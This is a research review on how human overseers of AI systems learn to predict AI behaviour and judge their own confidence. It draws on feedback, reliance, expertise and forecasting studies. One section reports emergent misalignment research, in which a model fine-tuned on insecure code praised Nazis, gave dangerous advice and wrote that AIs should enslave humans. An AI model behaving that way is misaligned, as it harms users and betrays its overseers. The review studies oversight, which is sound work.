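Diagnosis is closer to an overseer's work than judging brightness is, because the evidence is complex and a confident mistake can do harm. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 2021) gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 written cases, such as a patient with palpitations caused by panic disorder. For each case, the trainees wrote down the most likely diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. After each one, 34 trainees saw the correct diagnosis and compared it with their own, while the other 35 went straight to the next case.

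To compare confidence with accuracy, the researchers converted the confidence ratings to 0, 0.5 or 1 and subtracted the diagnosis score. Positive values in the last two rows indicate overconfidence, and negative values indicate underconfidence.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Confidence when right (1 to 9) | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence when wrong (1 to 9) | 5.30 | 5.11 |
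| Confidence minus accuracy when right | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Confidence minus accuracy when wrong | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Feedback did not significantly improve residents' calibration. It made them more underconfident about the cases they got right and had no detectable effect on their overconfidence about those they got wrong. With feedback, they were only 0.79 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 1.19 points without it, so their confidence had become, if anything, a worse guide to which diagnoses to doubt.

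Kuhn and colleagues suggest that residents who kept seeing their mistakes became more cautious about everything. An earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that people who are nearly always right can become well calibrated by giving high ratings every time, without judging each case. On hard cases, the same confidence rating cannot suit both right and wrong diagnoses.

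The researchers decided to separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones only after seeing the main results, so the increase in underconfidence needs confirming. The residents also saw only twelve cases, each about a different condition, which gave them little chance to learn which features of a case should make them doubtful. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback should cover the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so that doctors can identify such features. One possible sign of a difficult case is that experts slow down.

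Interns did better in Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. They diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then another ten without feedback, choosing from the same five options throughout. Accuracy on the final ten was 49% for interns who had received no feedback on the first 20, 65% for those who had been told whether they were right, and 68% for those who had also seen an explanation. The link between interns' average confidence and average accuracy was also stronger with feedback, though still weak.

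Staal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the interns became better at judging their own accuracy or just better at reading X-rays. Their measure also relies on averages, so it doesn't show whether an intern knew which of their diagnoses were wrong. Feedback made no difference to calibration on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two.

People may keep relying on a misleading cue even after a direct warning about it. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) reports four experiments on "judgements of learning", in which people predict what they will remember. Neither feedback on results nor written information about the illusion that misleading cues create reliably stopped people from using those cues. Similarly, an overseer who has read that fluent explanations inflate confidence could still find them convincing.

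### More escalations, no better aimed

If overseers responded to feedback as the residents did, they would escalate more cases without catching more failures. Suppose an overseer makes 100 forecasts, of which 20 are wrong, and escalates the 30 they feel least sure about, including 12 of the wrong ones. After a series of unpleasant surprises, the overseer loses confidence in another 15 forecasts, all of them right, and escalates those too. The same eight wrong forecasts still get through, and the share of escalated forecasts that are wrong falls from 40% to 27%.

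This is an extreme version of the pattern, since the residents also became slightly less confident when they were wrong. If the overseer instead picked the extra 15 cases at random from the 70 previously let through, they would catch one or two of the remaining eight wrong forecasts, or about one for every nine reviews. The extra reviews could be worthwhile if the agent might delete a customer's records, but not if the worst outcome is a badly named file.

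If an overseer has time for only 30 reviews a day, becoming less confident about everything doesn't help, because the 30 least certain cases stay the same.

### From laboratory tasks to AI agents

The strongest evidence for transfer is that participants' overall scores on the memory task improved in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues. But participants could have improved just by learning during training to answer mostly 3 or 4. That habit would produce good scores on either task, because both used the same four ratings and the researchers aimed for about 75% accuracy on both, except when the memory task used words.

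An overseer who took the same habit from a predictable agent to an unpredictable one would become overconfident. To test whether discrimination transfers, the second task would need a different success rate, so that copying the old level of confidence would not help. Carpenter and colleagues also found no sign that the people who improved most on brightness improved most on memory, as one might expect if they had developed a single general skill, but 29 people are too few to settle this. The researchers note that they showed transfer only between two-choice computer tasks, and that nobody knows how long the gains last.

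Forecasting an AI agent differs from both tasks in several ways.

| | Brightness and memory tasks | Forecasting an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | An answer they have just given | Something another system has yet to do |
| Possible outcomes | Two | Often many |
| Share of judgements that are right | Held near 75% in most tasks | Unknown, and can change with the agent |
| Where doubt might come from | A faint image or a weak memory | The agent's instructions, past actions and current situation |

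The most important difference is probably where the doubt comes from. When an image is faint, people find it hard to judge and are also more likely to be wrong, so their hesitation is a sign of likely error. An overseer's hesitation about an agent is informative only if the agent tends to behave unexpectedly in the cases the overseer finds hard to predict. Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT that the tasks people find easy may be no easier for the AI. Overseers would therefore have to learn what makes the particular agent fail, as well as learning to notice their own hesitation.

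A more recent experiment is somewhat closer to oversight, although it also involved judgements about dots. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a group of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial agents. These simple simulated advisers differed in accuracy, average confidence, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants worked with each one for 54 trials and saw the correct answer every time.

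Participants adjusted how much they relied on each agent, and this generally improved their decisions. But they often failed to apply what they knew about an agent to the individual case. For example, one agent's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right and another's was useless, so participants should have given the same expression of confidence much more weight when it came from the first. They still made such errors in a second experiment, even though the researchers had described each agent's strengths and weaknesses beforehand. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people had the information they needed but processed it poorly.

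These participants weighed advice about dots rather than forecasting what an agent would do. Even so, the result suggests that an accurate profile of an AI system may not be enough for overseers to recognise when the system will surprise them. They may also need practice applying that profile to individual cases.

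## What practice with a particular AI system teaches

An overseer who works with one AI system every day has a chance to learn how it behaves. Overseers start out expecting the system to behave much as a person would, and experience may replace this expectation with knowledge of what the system does. Several researchers have tested this by letting people practise on one model or by teaching them where it fails. Most of their results concern AI behaviour directly, unlike the results from studies that used quizzes, dots and medical cases.

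Practice makes people better at predicting an AI, sometimes within half an hour. It is much less clear whether practice also teaches them which of their predictions to trust, because researchers have mostly recorded what people predicted, or whether they relied on the AI, and not how sure they were of their predictions.

### Fifty examples with immediate feedback

The earliest of these experiments used the picture-question model that counted badly. Participants predicted either whether it would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tested 88 participants who had no training. These participants predicted success on 75% of the questions, but the model got only 62% right. They often expected it to count correctly. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate than their predictions.

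In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), each participant worked with one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures. For each of the first 50 pictures, participants predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or what it would answer, depending on the task. The trained group immediately saw the actual result after each prediction, along with a running score. The untrained group got no feedback. Both groups then made predictions for the other 50 pictures without feedback.

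| | Correct about success or failure | Correct about the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% (always predict success) | 31.4% (always name the model's most common answer to that question) |
| Untrained group | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Trained group | 75.8% | 51.1% |

People got much better at predicting the model's exact answers, and learning its most common answer to each question could account for only about a third of the gain. Feedback did teach people these common answers, such as the "no" the model usually gave to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. But they also learned which kinds of answer to expect, such as "daytime" instead of a clock time, and which features of a picture went with which answer.

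The 13-point gain in predicting success is harder to interpret. Each participant saw only one question, so they could have improved just by learning how often the model got that question right. If it failed on 70% of the counting pictures, for example, a participant who always predicted failure would be right 70% of the time without distinguishing between pictures. The published averages do not separate learning the failure rate from the more useful skill of recognizing which pictures the model will get wrong.

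Feedback can also correct people's mistaken ideas. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts an AI had written. They were right 65% of the time with feedback and 55% without it. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a bad strategy, and this pattern did not appear in the group that got feedback. Recognising AI writing is a different task from predicting what an AI will do, but an overseer could hold on to a wrong theory about an agent in the same way.

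Only 28 people in the picture experiment took part in the comparison between training and no training, or about seven for each group and task. In a group of seven, one person who scores 30 points above the rest raises the average by about 4 points. The gain in exact answers is too large for one such score to matter much, but the gain in predicting success is less certain.

The model was also much easier to learn than a current AI agent. It always gave the same answer to the same question and picture, it had only 1,000 answers to choose from, and each participant saw it answer a single question over and over. A coding agent can respond differently to the same instruction, and its next step depends on everything it has done so far. In informal tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people's skill carried over from one picture-question model to another. This may not be true of agents,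 and an update to an agent can make what an overseer has learned out of date.

### Explanations and grouped examples

Some participants also saw information about how the model had reached its answer. One display was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. Two others mapped the parts of the picture that had most influenced the model, and one of these also highlighted words in the question. None of the displays significantly improved predictions, whether people saw them with feedback, without it, or only during training.

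There was little to learn from the bar chart. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested how well simple programs could predict the model's success from the same information. A rule based on the model's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, and a small neural network that used all five figures was right 61% of the time. People given only feedback were right 76% of the time. A network that used the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time, so the model's internal state contained useful warning signs that no participant saw.

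The maps contained somewhat more information. A network that combined one kind of map with the question reached 73%. People may have failed to extract this information, or feedback may have already taught them the same thing. With only 14 people for each display and task, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the displays.

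Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed some participants groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer, and asked them to guess that answer. During training, these participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw one picture at a time. But when later tested on single pictures, they were right 42% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had trained on single pictures. The researchers suggest that people who looked for what a group had in common failed to learn how the model reacted to individual pictures.

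This result came from only 14 people, but it shows how practice could mislead overseers about their own progress. Anyone who judged the two methods by scores during training would have chosen the worse one. A company that trains overseers on sorted collections of typical failures should therefore test them on unsorted cases, one at a time, before it trusts their predictions.

### Learning an AI's separate strengths and weaknesses

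Most AI systems do many kinds of tasks, and an overseer needs to know how reliable the system is at each. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested how well people learn this. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well on each topic as the other people, so any difference between the estimates for AI and for people reflected what participants believed about AI.

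Without feedback, participants expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 on average, and an AI to beat them by 3.0. With feedback, their estimates became more accurate over the first four to six sets, then improved more slowly. After 16 sets, they still rated the better AI models about 0.6 points higher than equally good people.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others, but their estimates for the four topics stayed too close together. When the weaker AI models did worse than expected, participants lowered their estimates for every topic by similar amounts, even for mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. As with Stone and Opel's calibration feedback, people learned mainly about the general level of performance.

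Some caution was reasonable, because each topic came up only four times and a score out of 12 depends partly on luck. A system that gets half of all questions right will score from 4 to 8 about 85% of the time. But luck affected the human scores just as much, and participants were more willing to believe that another person's abilities differed than that an AI's did. The crowd workers in this experiment judged older language models on trivia, so professional overseers may do better with systems they know well. An overseer who was equally reluctant to believe that an AI's abilities differ would trust it too much on its weakest tasks and too little on its strongest.

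### Teaching people where a model fails

Teaching may spare overseers from having to discover an AI's weak points. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach participants an AI's weak points with nine examples. Participants read passages from Wikipedia and either answered a question or pressed a button to let the AI answer it. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as films or football, and always wrong on the others.

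For each example, participants chose what to do, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and looked at two related cases. They then wrote a lesson about when to trust the AI. In the test that followed, they could reread their lessons but not see the AI's answers, so they had to predict whether the AI would be right.

Only 25 of the 50 people who received this teaching wrote the right lessons. The AI always succeeded or always failed on a given topic, and few real systems would be as easy to learn. Some of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at "people" when it was good only at musicians. Participants with the right lessons scored 63 out of 100 on average, compared with 54 for the rest. The lessons may not explain all of this difference, since careful people probably write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

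Even the people who had written the right lessons often failed to apply them. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed questions to it at random would have scored 47% on those questions, and these participants scored 53%. They barely managed to pick out the topics on which the AI was reliable, even with their own lessons on the screen. Zonca and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing about an adviser and using that knowledge in individual cases.

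People who received the teaching scored about the same overall as an untaught group (both 58). They did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves, but they also handed the AI more questions that it got wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teaching because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) generated the lessons automatically, no longer relying on participants to work them out. Their program searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group and revises the description using counterexamples. In training, participants try a case from each group, learn whether they and the AI were right, and read the group's description, along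 with how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. They then repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The training helped when people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition model. Accuracy was 82.6% with the training and 77.2% without it. The training had no effect in a second test, where people answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects with the help of GPT-3.5 (74.4% with it and 75.0% without). These figures measure the accuracy of the person and the AI together, so they don't show whether people became better at predicting the AI.

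### Knowing that an AI will fail without knowing the answer

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) argues that joint accuracy can hide what people have learned. Someone may realise that the AI will probably get a question wrong but use its answer anyway, because they have no better one. This could easily have happened in the GPT-3.5 test, where people working alone got 53% of the questions right and the AI got 73%.

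They therefore repeated the test with 20 doctoral students and friends under the same rules, but this time asked them to say, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. Participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). This measure is more relevant to overseers than joint accuracy because they can escalate a doubtful case.

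The improvement depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. A rule can therefore create new errors when overseers apply it to the wrong cases. These errors may be hard to notice because the rule gives the overseer a reason for the prediction.

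The study had no untaught comparison group, and people may improve on questions they see twice. The participants were also not typical users. The researchers had given up on recruiting online after trusting only two of six trial participants to have understood the task. People could answer "uncertain", but the published scores measure only how often they were correct, not whether they were uncertain about the right questions.

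Teaching of this kind also needs failures that form a pattern. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

- coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors
- error ratio = the AI's errors in the group ÷ its correct answers in the group

Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 tasks, and 6 of them are among the 12 tasks that involve dates. This group has a coverage of 30% (6 of the 20 errors) and an error ratio of 1 (6 errors to 6 tasks done correctly). A warning about dates would alert an overseer to those 6 errors, but half of its alarms would be false. A group as broad as "difficult tasks" could have higher coverage but a much lower error ratio, so a warning about it would be of little use.

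On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers looked for skills on which the model failed at least one time in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. (They excluded one other skill, with an accuracy of 0%, as an outlier.) An overseer who had learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89% of its errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but the comparison suggests that better models may have fewer patterns of failure for overseers to learn.

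Automatic methods for describing the patterns are also unreliable. Stringham and colleagues scored how well several methods recovered known failure patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The program from the 2023 experiment scored at most 3.25, while a language model that was simply given all the errors and asked what they had in common often scored close to 4. Some of the rules in the GPT-3.5 test may therefore have been too vague to help.

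### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

How much people rely on an AI also depends on how far they trust their own judgement. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve reliance by correcting this self-confidence. Their experiments dealt with people's confidence in their own guesses about whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, so they are only indirectly relevant to forecasts of an AI.

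In an initial experiment, 94 people guessed incomes, stated their confidence, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. People with poorer calibration made more wrong decisions, both when the AI was right (correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). This does not prove that miscalibration caused the errors. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes may be overconfident because their accuracy is low, and will also make more wrong decisions whatever the AI suggests.

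The researchers then compared three ways of improving calibration, without an AI.

| Method | What participants did | Did calibration improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Before rating their confidence, said what favoured the other answer and why they might be wrong | Yes |
| Bet | Chose how much of a small bonus to stake on each guess, without seeing the results | No clear improvement |
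| Feedback | Saw after each guess whether they had been right and whether their confidence had suited the result, and later a graph of their calibration | Yes |

People found thinking the opposite more demanding and liked it less. The failure of betting is unsurprising, since participants never saw their winnings and so learned nothing new about how often they were right.

In a final experiment, people with calibrated self-confidence made better decisions alongside an AI. They rejected its correct suggestions less often, but were no better at rejecting its wrong ones. This is probably because self-doubt makes people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it is right. People who learn that they are right only 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure have a good reason to listen to advice, but no new reason to suspect that the advice is wrong. Overseers must catch an AI's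 errors, so they need to know when to doubt the AI as well as when to doubt themselves.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Knowing About Knowing* that the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they do, can stop people from relying on AI appropriately. Their remedy is a tutorial that shows people that they have overestimated themselves. Ma and colleagues object that such a tutorial corrects people's view of their ability at the task as a whole, but people have to accept or reject the AI's advice case by case.

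### Predictions, confidence and reliance

These studies measured different things, so a positive result in one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another.

| Study | Predictions of the AI | Confidence in those predictions | Reliance on the AI, or joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Improved | Not recorded | Not measured |
| Kelly and colleagues | Improved, but stayed too uniform across topics | Not recorded | Not measured |
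| Mozannar and colleagues, nine examples | Half wrote the right lessons | Not recorded | No overall gain |
| Mozannar and colleagues, written rules | Not measured | Not recorded | Better in one of two tasks |
| Stringham and colleagues | Improved, but worsened in some subjects | Only an "uncertain" option | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues | Not measured | Not recorded; confidence in own guesses improved | Fewer correct suggestions rejected, no fewer wrong ones accepted |

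The tutorial by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju belongs with the work of Ma and colleagues, because it targets people's view of their own ability.

None of the studies in the table shows that practice made people's confidence in their predictions of an AI more accurate, and practice may even make it less accurate, as the art lecture did on Stone and Opel's easy slides. If practice with the picture-question model raised people's average confidence from 65% to 90% while their accuracy rose from 63% to 76%, their overconfidence would grow from 2 points to 14. If each person gave every prediction the same confidence, their Brier score would still improve, from about 0.23 to 0.20, because the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss in calibration. A trainer who looked only at accuracy, or even at the Brier score, would conclude that the practice had worked, although the overseers had become less likely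 to check the predictions they got wrong.

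## What expertise adds

Overseers learn about one AI system through practice, but many also bring expertise from elsewhere. A company that needs people to supervise a coding agent could hire experienced programmers, AI researchers, or people with a good record of forecasting other things. Each group has useful knowledge but may lack something else the work requires.

| Expertise | What it helps an overseer judge | What it may leave out |
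|---|---|---|
| In the task the AI performs | Whether deleting a folder would do harm | What the agent will do next |
| In AI research | How training tends to shape a model | What this model will do in a new situation |
| In forecasting | How to turn evidence into a probability | What counts as evidence about the agent |

Expertise might make forecasts more accurate, make confidence a better guide to accuracy, or only make people more confident. Weather forecasters and natural scientists show that experts can learn the limits of their predictions. The results for AI researchers and software developers are less encouraging, although these groups gave only predictions, not their confidence in them.

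### When experts' confidence is trustworthy

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, compared thousands of rain forecasts by US forecasters with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was similarly close at other probabilities. The forecasters in Brier's 1950 table were much less well calibrated. But since 1965, US forecasters had been giving the public a probability of rain every day and learning the outcome within a day or so.

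The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when such skill should be expected in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for his work on errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein for studying experts such as firefighters, who often make good decisions within seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- the environment is regular enough that the available cues really do indicate what will happen, and
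- the expert has had a good chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Nobody can be sure whether it will rain tomorrow, but similar weather patterns lead to rain about as often this year as last. Individual stocks offer few stable cues, so decades of practice at picking them teach little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions for skill hold, because people feel sure when their information forms a consistent story, even if the information is poor. They added that professionals are often skilled at only some parts of their job and do not know which parts those are.

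That warning applies to all three kinds of overseer. A programmer with twenty years' experience has had constant feedback on code but little on agents. An AI researcher may have studied dozens of models but never seen the effects of a new training method. Experienced forecasters have practised giving probabilities, but not necessarily about anything like an agent. In the tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed, extra years of practice did not improve calibration. This may be because each question concerned a different event, so cues carried over less well than they do in daily rain forecasts.

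### Scientists who knew which experiments they could predict

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested experts in physics, biology and chemistry on questions nobody could have practised directly. They took 405 questions from experiments published after March 2025 and gave each to someone with relevant expertise. About three-quarters of these experts held doctorates. The experts read how an experiment was set up and what it measured, then predicted the result. They also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

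The experts were right only about 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose with how feasible they thought prediction was, from about 5% when they thought it impossible to about 80% when they thought it very feasible. The 15 language models that answered the same questions had similar overall accuracy, from 14% to 26%, but were right about 20% of the time whatever feasibility rating they gave.

This is better described as discrimination than as strong calibration, the term Sehwag and colleagues use, because a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability. The experts must also have given their top rating rarely, because their overall accuracy did not exceed 20%. If they were right 80% of the time at that rating and at least 5% of the time at the others, they gave it to at most a fifth of the questions. A laboratory could therefore have relied on only a small share of their predictions and would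 still have had to run most of the experiments.

Some of this discrimination may come from the form of the questions. Two-fifths were multiple choice with three or four options, so random guessing could get up to a third of them right, while others asked for a number within a narrow range. Experts who rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible would seem to discriminate even if they couldn't judge which experiments were more predictable. The experts may also have had better access to information. One physicist's published answer cites figures from earlier papers, whereas the models could not search the web. An expert who finds a nearly identical experiment has good reason to call the result predictable, but an overseer who must decide within seconds usually can't look for one.

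The experts were forecasting natural-science experiments, not AI behaviour, but their ratings of how predictable each experiment was were a better guide to the models' errors than the models' own ratings. The models were more accurate on the experiments that the experts had rated as more predictable. By contrast, Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difficulty of a school mathematics problem for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

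The two results are compatible if AI systems fail for different reasons. Some experiments are hard to predict because no one yet knows the relevant facts, which handicaps a model as much as a scientist. A model that fails at an easy sum has a weakness of its own that knowledge of arithmetic does not reveal. Expertise in the task may therefore help an overseer foresee errors when an AI lacks information that anyone would need, such as the contents of a folder it has not opened. It should help less with habits peculiar to the model. (If question format explains much of the experts' discrimination, it may explain this result too, since the models also did best on multiple choice.)

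### A result that surprised AI researchers

AI researchers should be best placed to predict a model's odd behaviour. The best-known test of whether they can involves emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported this effect in early 2025, after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April, said the trained model sometimes expressed admiration for Nazis, gave dangerous advice or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely vanished when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

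Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. According to Evans's announcement of the findings, respondents saw a long list of possible experiments and outcomes that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. In a later 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called it "a little survey" and did not say how many people took part. He also knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

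A major strength of the survey is that respondents did not already know the result, which tends to make people think they would have expected it. But the survey asked for surprise rather than probabilities, so we cannot tell from it whether the researchers were overconfident. Suppose a researcher gives each of twenty strange outcomes a 5% chance. One of them should come true, and it will surprise the researcher even if they are perfectly calibrated. The team also chose to ask about this result after it had surprised them, so it is a poor sample of AI experiments in general. A fairer test would compare how surprising researchers found the real outcomes with how surprising they found the false ones on the list, but Evans's description covers only the real ones.

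The team had not foreseen the effect either. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley attributes the discovery largely to luck. The experiment was a low-priority addition to another project, meant to test whether a model can report that it writes insecure code. Betley happened to ask the trained model to rate its alignment with human values and was surprised by the low rating. A colleague then suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been so weak that they would probably have missed it. Even with the full set, the model gave a misaligned answer to one of the main test questions only about 5% of the time.

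### Whether anybody had predicted it

After publication, some people replied that the result was unsurprising, since the team had deliberately trained a model to do something harmful. The paper's referees at *Nature* disagreed with each other about whether it was surprising, according to the published *Peer Review File*. One called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another argued that it was unsurprising because earlier research had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere.

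Betley and colleagues answered that the referee had explained a different effect. A model that no longer refuses will help a user who asks for something harmful. Their model volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions and, as Evans points out, still refused most harmful requests. The reply is convincing on this point. A researcher who relied on the refusal theory would have predicted a compliant model and looked for the wrong behaviour.

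Other people had expected only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb its other preferences in unpredictable ways. They were right, but the forecast was of little use to an overseer, who would have a reason to test the model more widely but would not know which tests to run. Predicting unspecified trouble differs from predicting a particular change much as Failure Prediction differs from Knowledge Prediction in the picture-question experiments.

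Later teams produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow sets of examples, so an informed researcher would now expect it in cases that would have seemed absurd in 2024. However, model developers can still miss it. According to Evans's account, recorded by 80,000 Hours, Anthropic trained models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure their capabilities. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned in general, which Anthropic had not intended and did not at first realise.

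More recent work suggests that the new expectations may also be unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this apparent realignment came from a difference in response length, and once the researchers removed that difference, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) looks for a more general basis for prediction. It examines whether the original model already represents the bad behaviours and the training examples in similar ways. If it does, the spread of bad behaviour might be predictable from the model even when it seems bizarre to people.

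*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet predict such effects well and rely on rules of thumb from earlier experiments. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the regularities may exist, but researchers have had few chances to learn them. A weather forecaster sees hundreds of days of weather a year, while an AI researcher may see a particular combination of model and training data only once.

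### Choosing the better of two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested AI researchers on more ordinary results. For each question, participants read about two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicted which had done better on a set of standard tests. These forecasts were about a method's average performance, not what a system will do in a particular case.

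The researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, and assigned five to each of five topics, such as reasoning or AI agents. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic, and the rest had read widely on it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The group's answer for each of the 45 pairs was the majority vote.

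| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. The figure for the best experts overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues identified them using the same questions they were scored on, and the luckiest of five guessers will usually beat 50%. The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers. It outscored the majority vote by seven pairs, which could be chance in such a small sample. The evidence that the system can predict research results is much stronger than the evidence that it beats experts, because it was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance.

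The sample is also small enough that the experts may have some skill. If the majority vote's true accuracy is 60%, it would still get 22 or fewer of 45 pairs right about one time in eleven. A true accuracy of 80%, which people might expect of specialists, is very unlikely.

The experts agreed with each other more than they would have by guessing. An individual's answer matched the majority vote 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. The experts seem to have shared some beliefs about what makes a method work, but those beliefs did not help. One may have been that sophisticated methods work better. In a subset of pairs where the more mathematically complex method was worse, the experts often chose it anyway.

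Each expert gave a choice and a written reason but no confidence rating, so the overall accuracy of 49% doesn't show how well they knew when they could predict. The 22 correct answers could include 8 of 10 pairs about which the experts felt sure and 14 of the other 35. Their confidence would then be informative, as it was in *SciPredict*. Or they might have felt equally sure about every pair. Even then, experts who predict no better than chance are safer overseers if they know it. If each answer had a 50% chance of being right, stating 50% confidence throughout would give a Brier score of 0.25, while stating 80% would give a worse score of 0.34.

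The AI system learned to predict these outcomes from past results, which suggests that they are regular enough to learn, at least for a system that can study thousands of scored examples. The human experts had read many papers, but probably few had written down thousands of predictions and checked each one.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experienced software developers have expertise in the task and direct experience of what AI does for them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well such developers can judge whether AI speeds up their work. They tested learning from experience rather than forecasting of an AI's behaviour, but the two are related because AI saves time only if it does what the developer needs.

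The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. After the study, developers estimated how much AI had changed their speed overall. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted the result and could each earn up to $50 for an accurate answer.

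| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| Developers, in advance | 24% less |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

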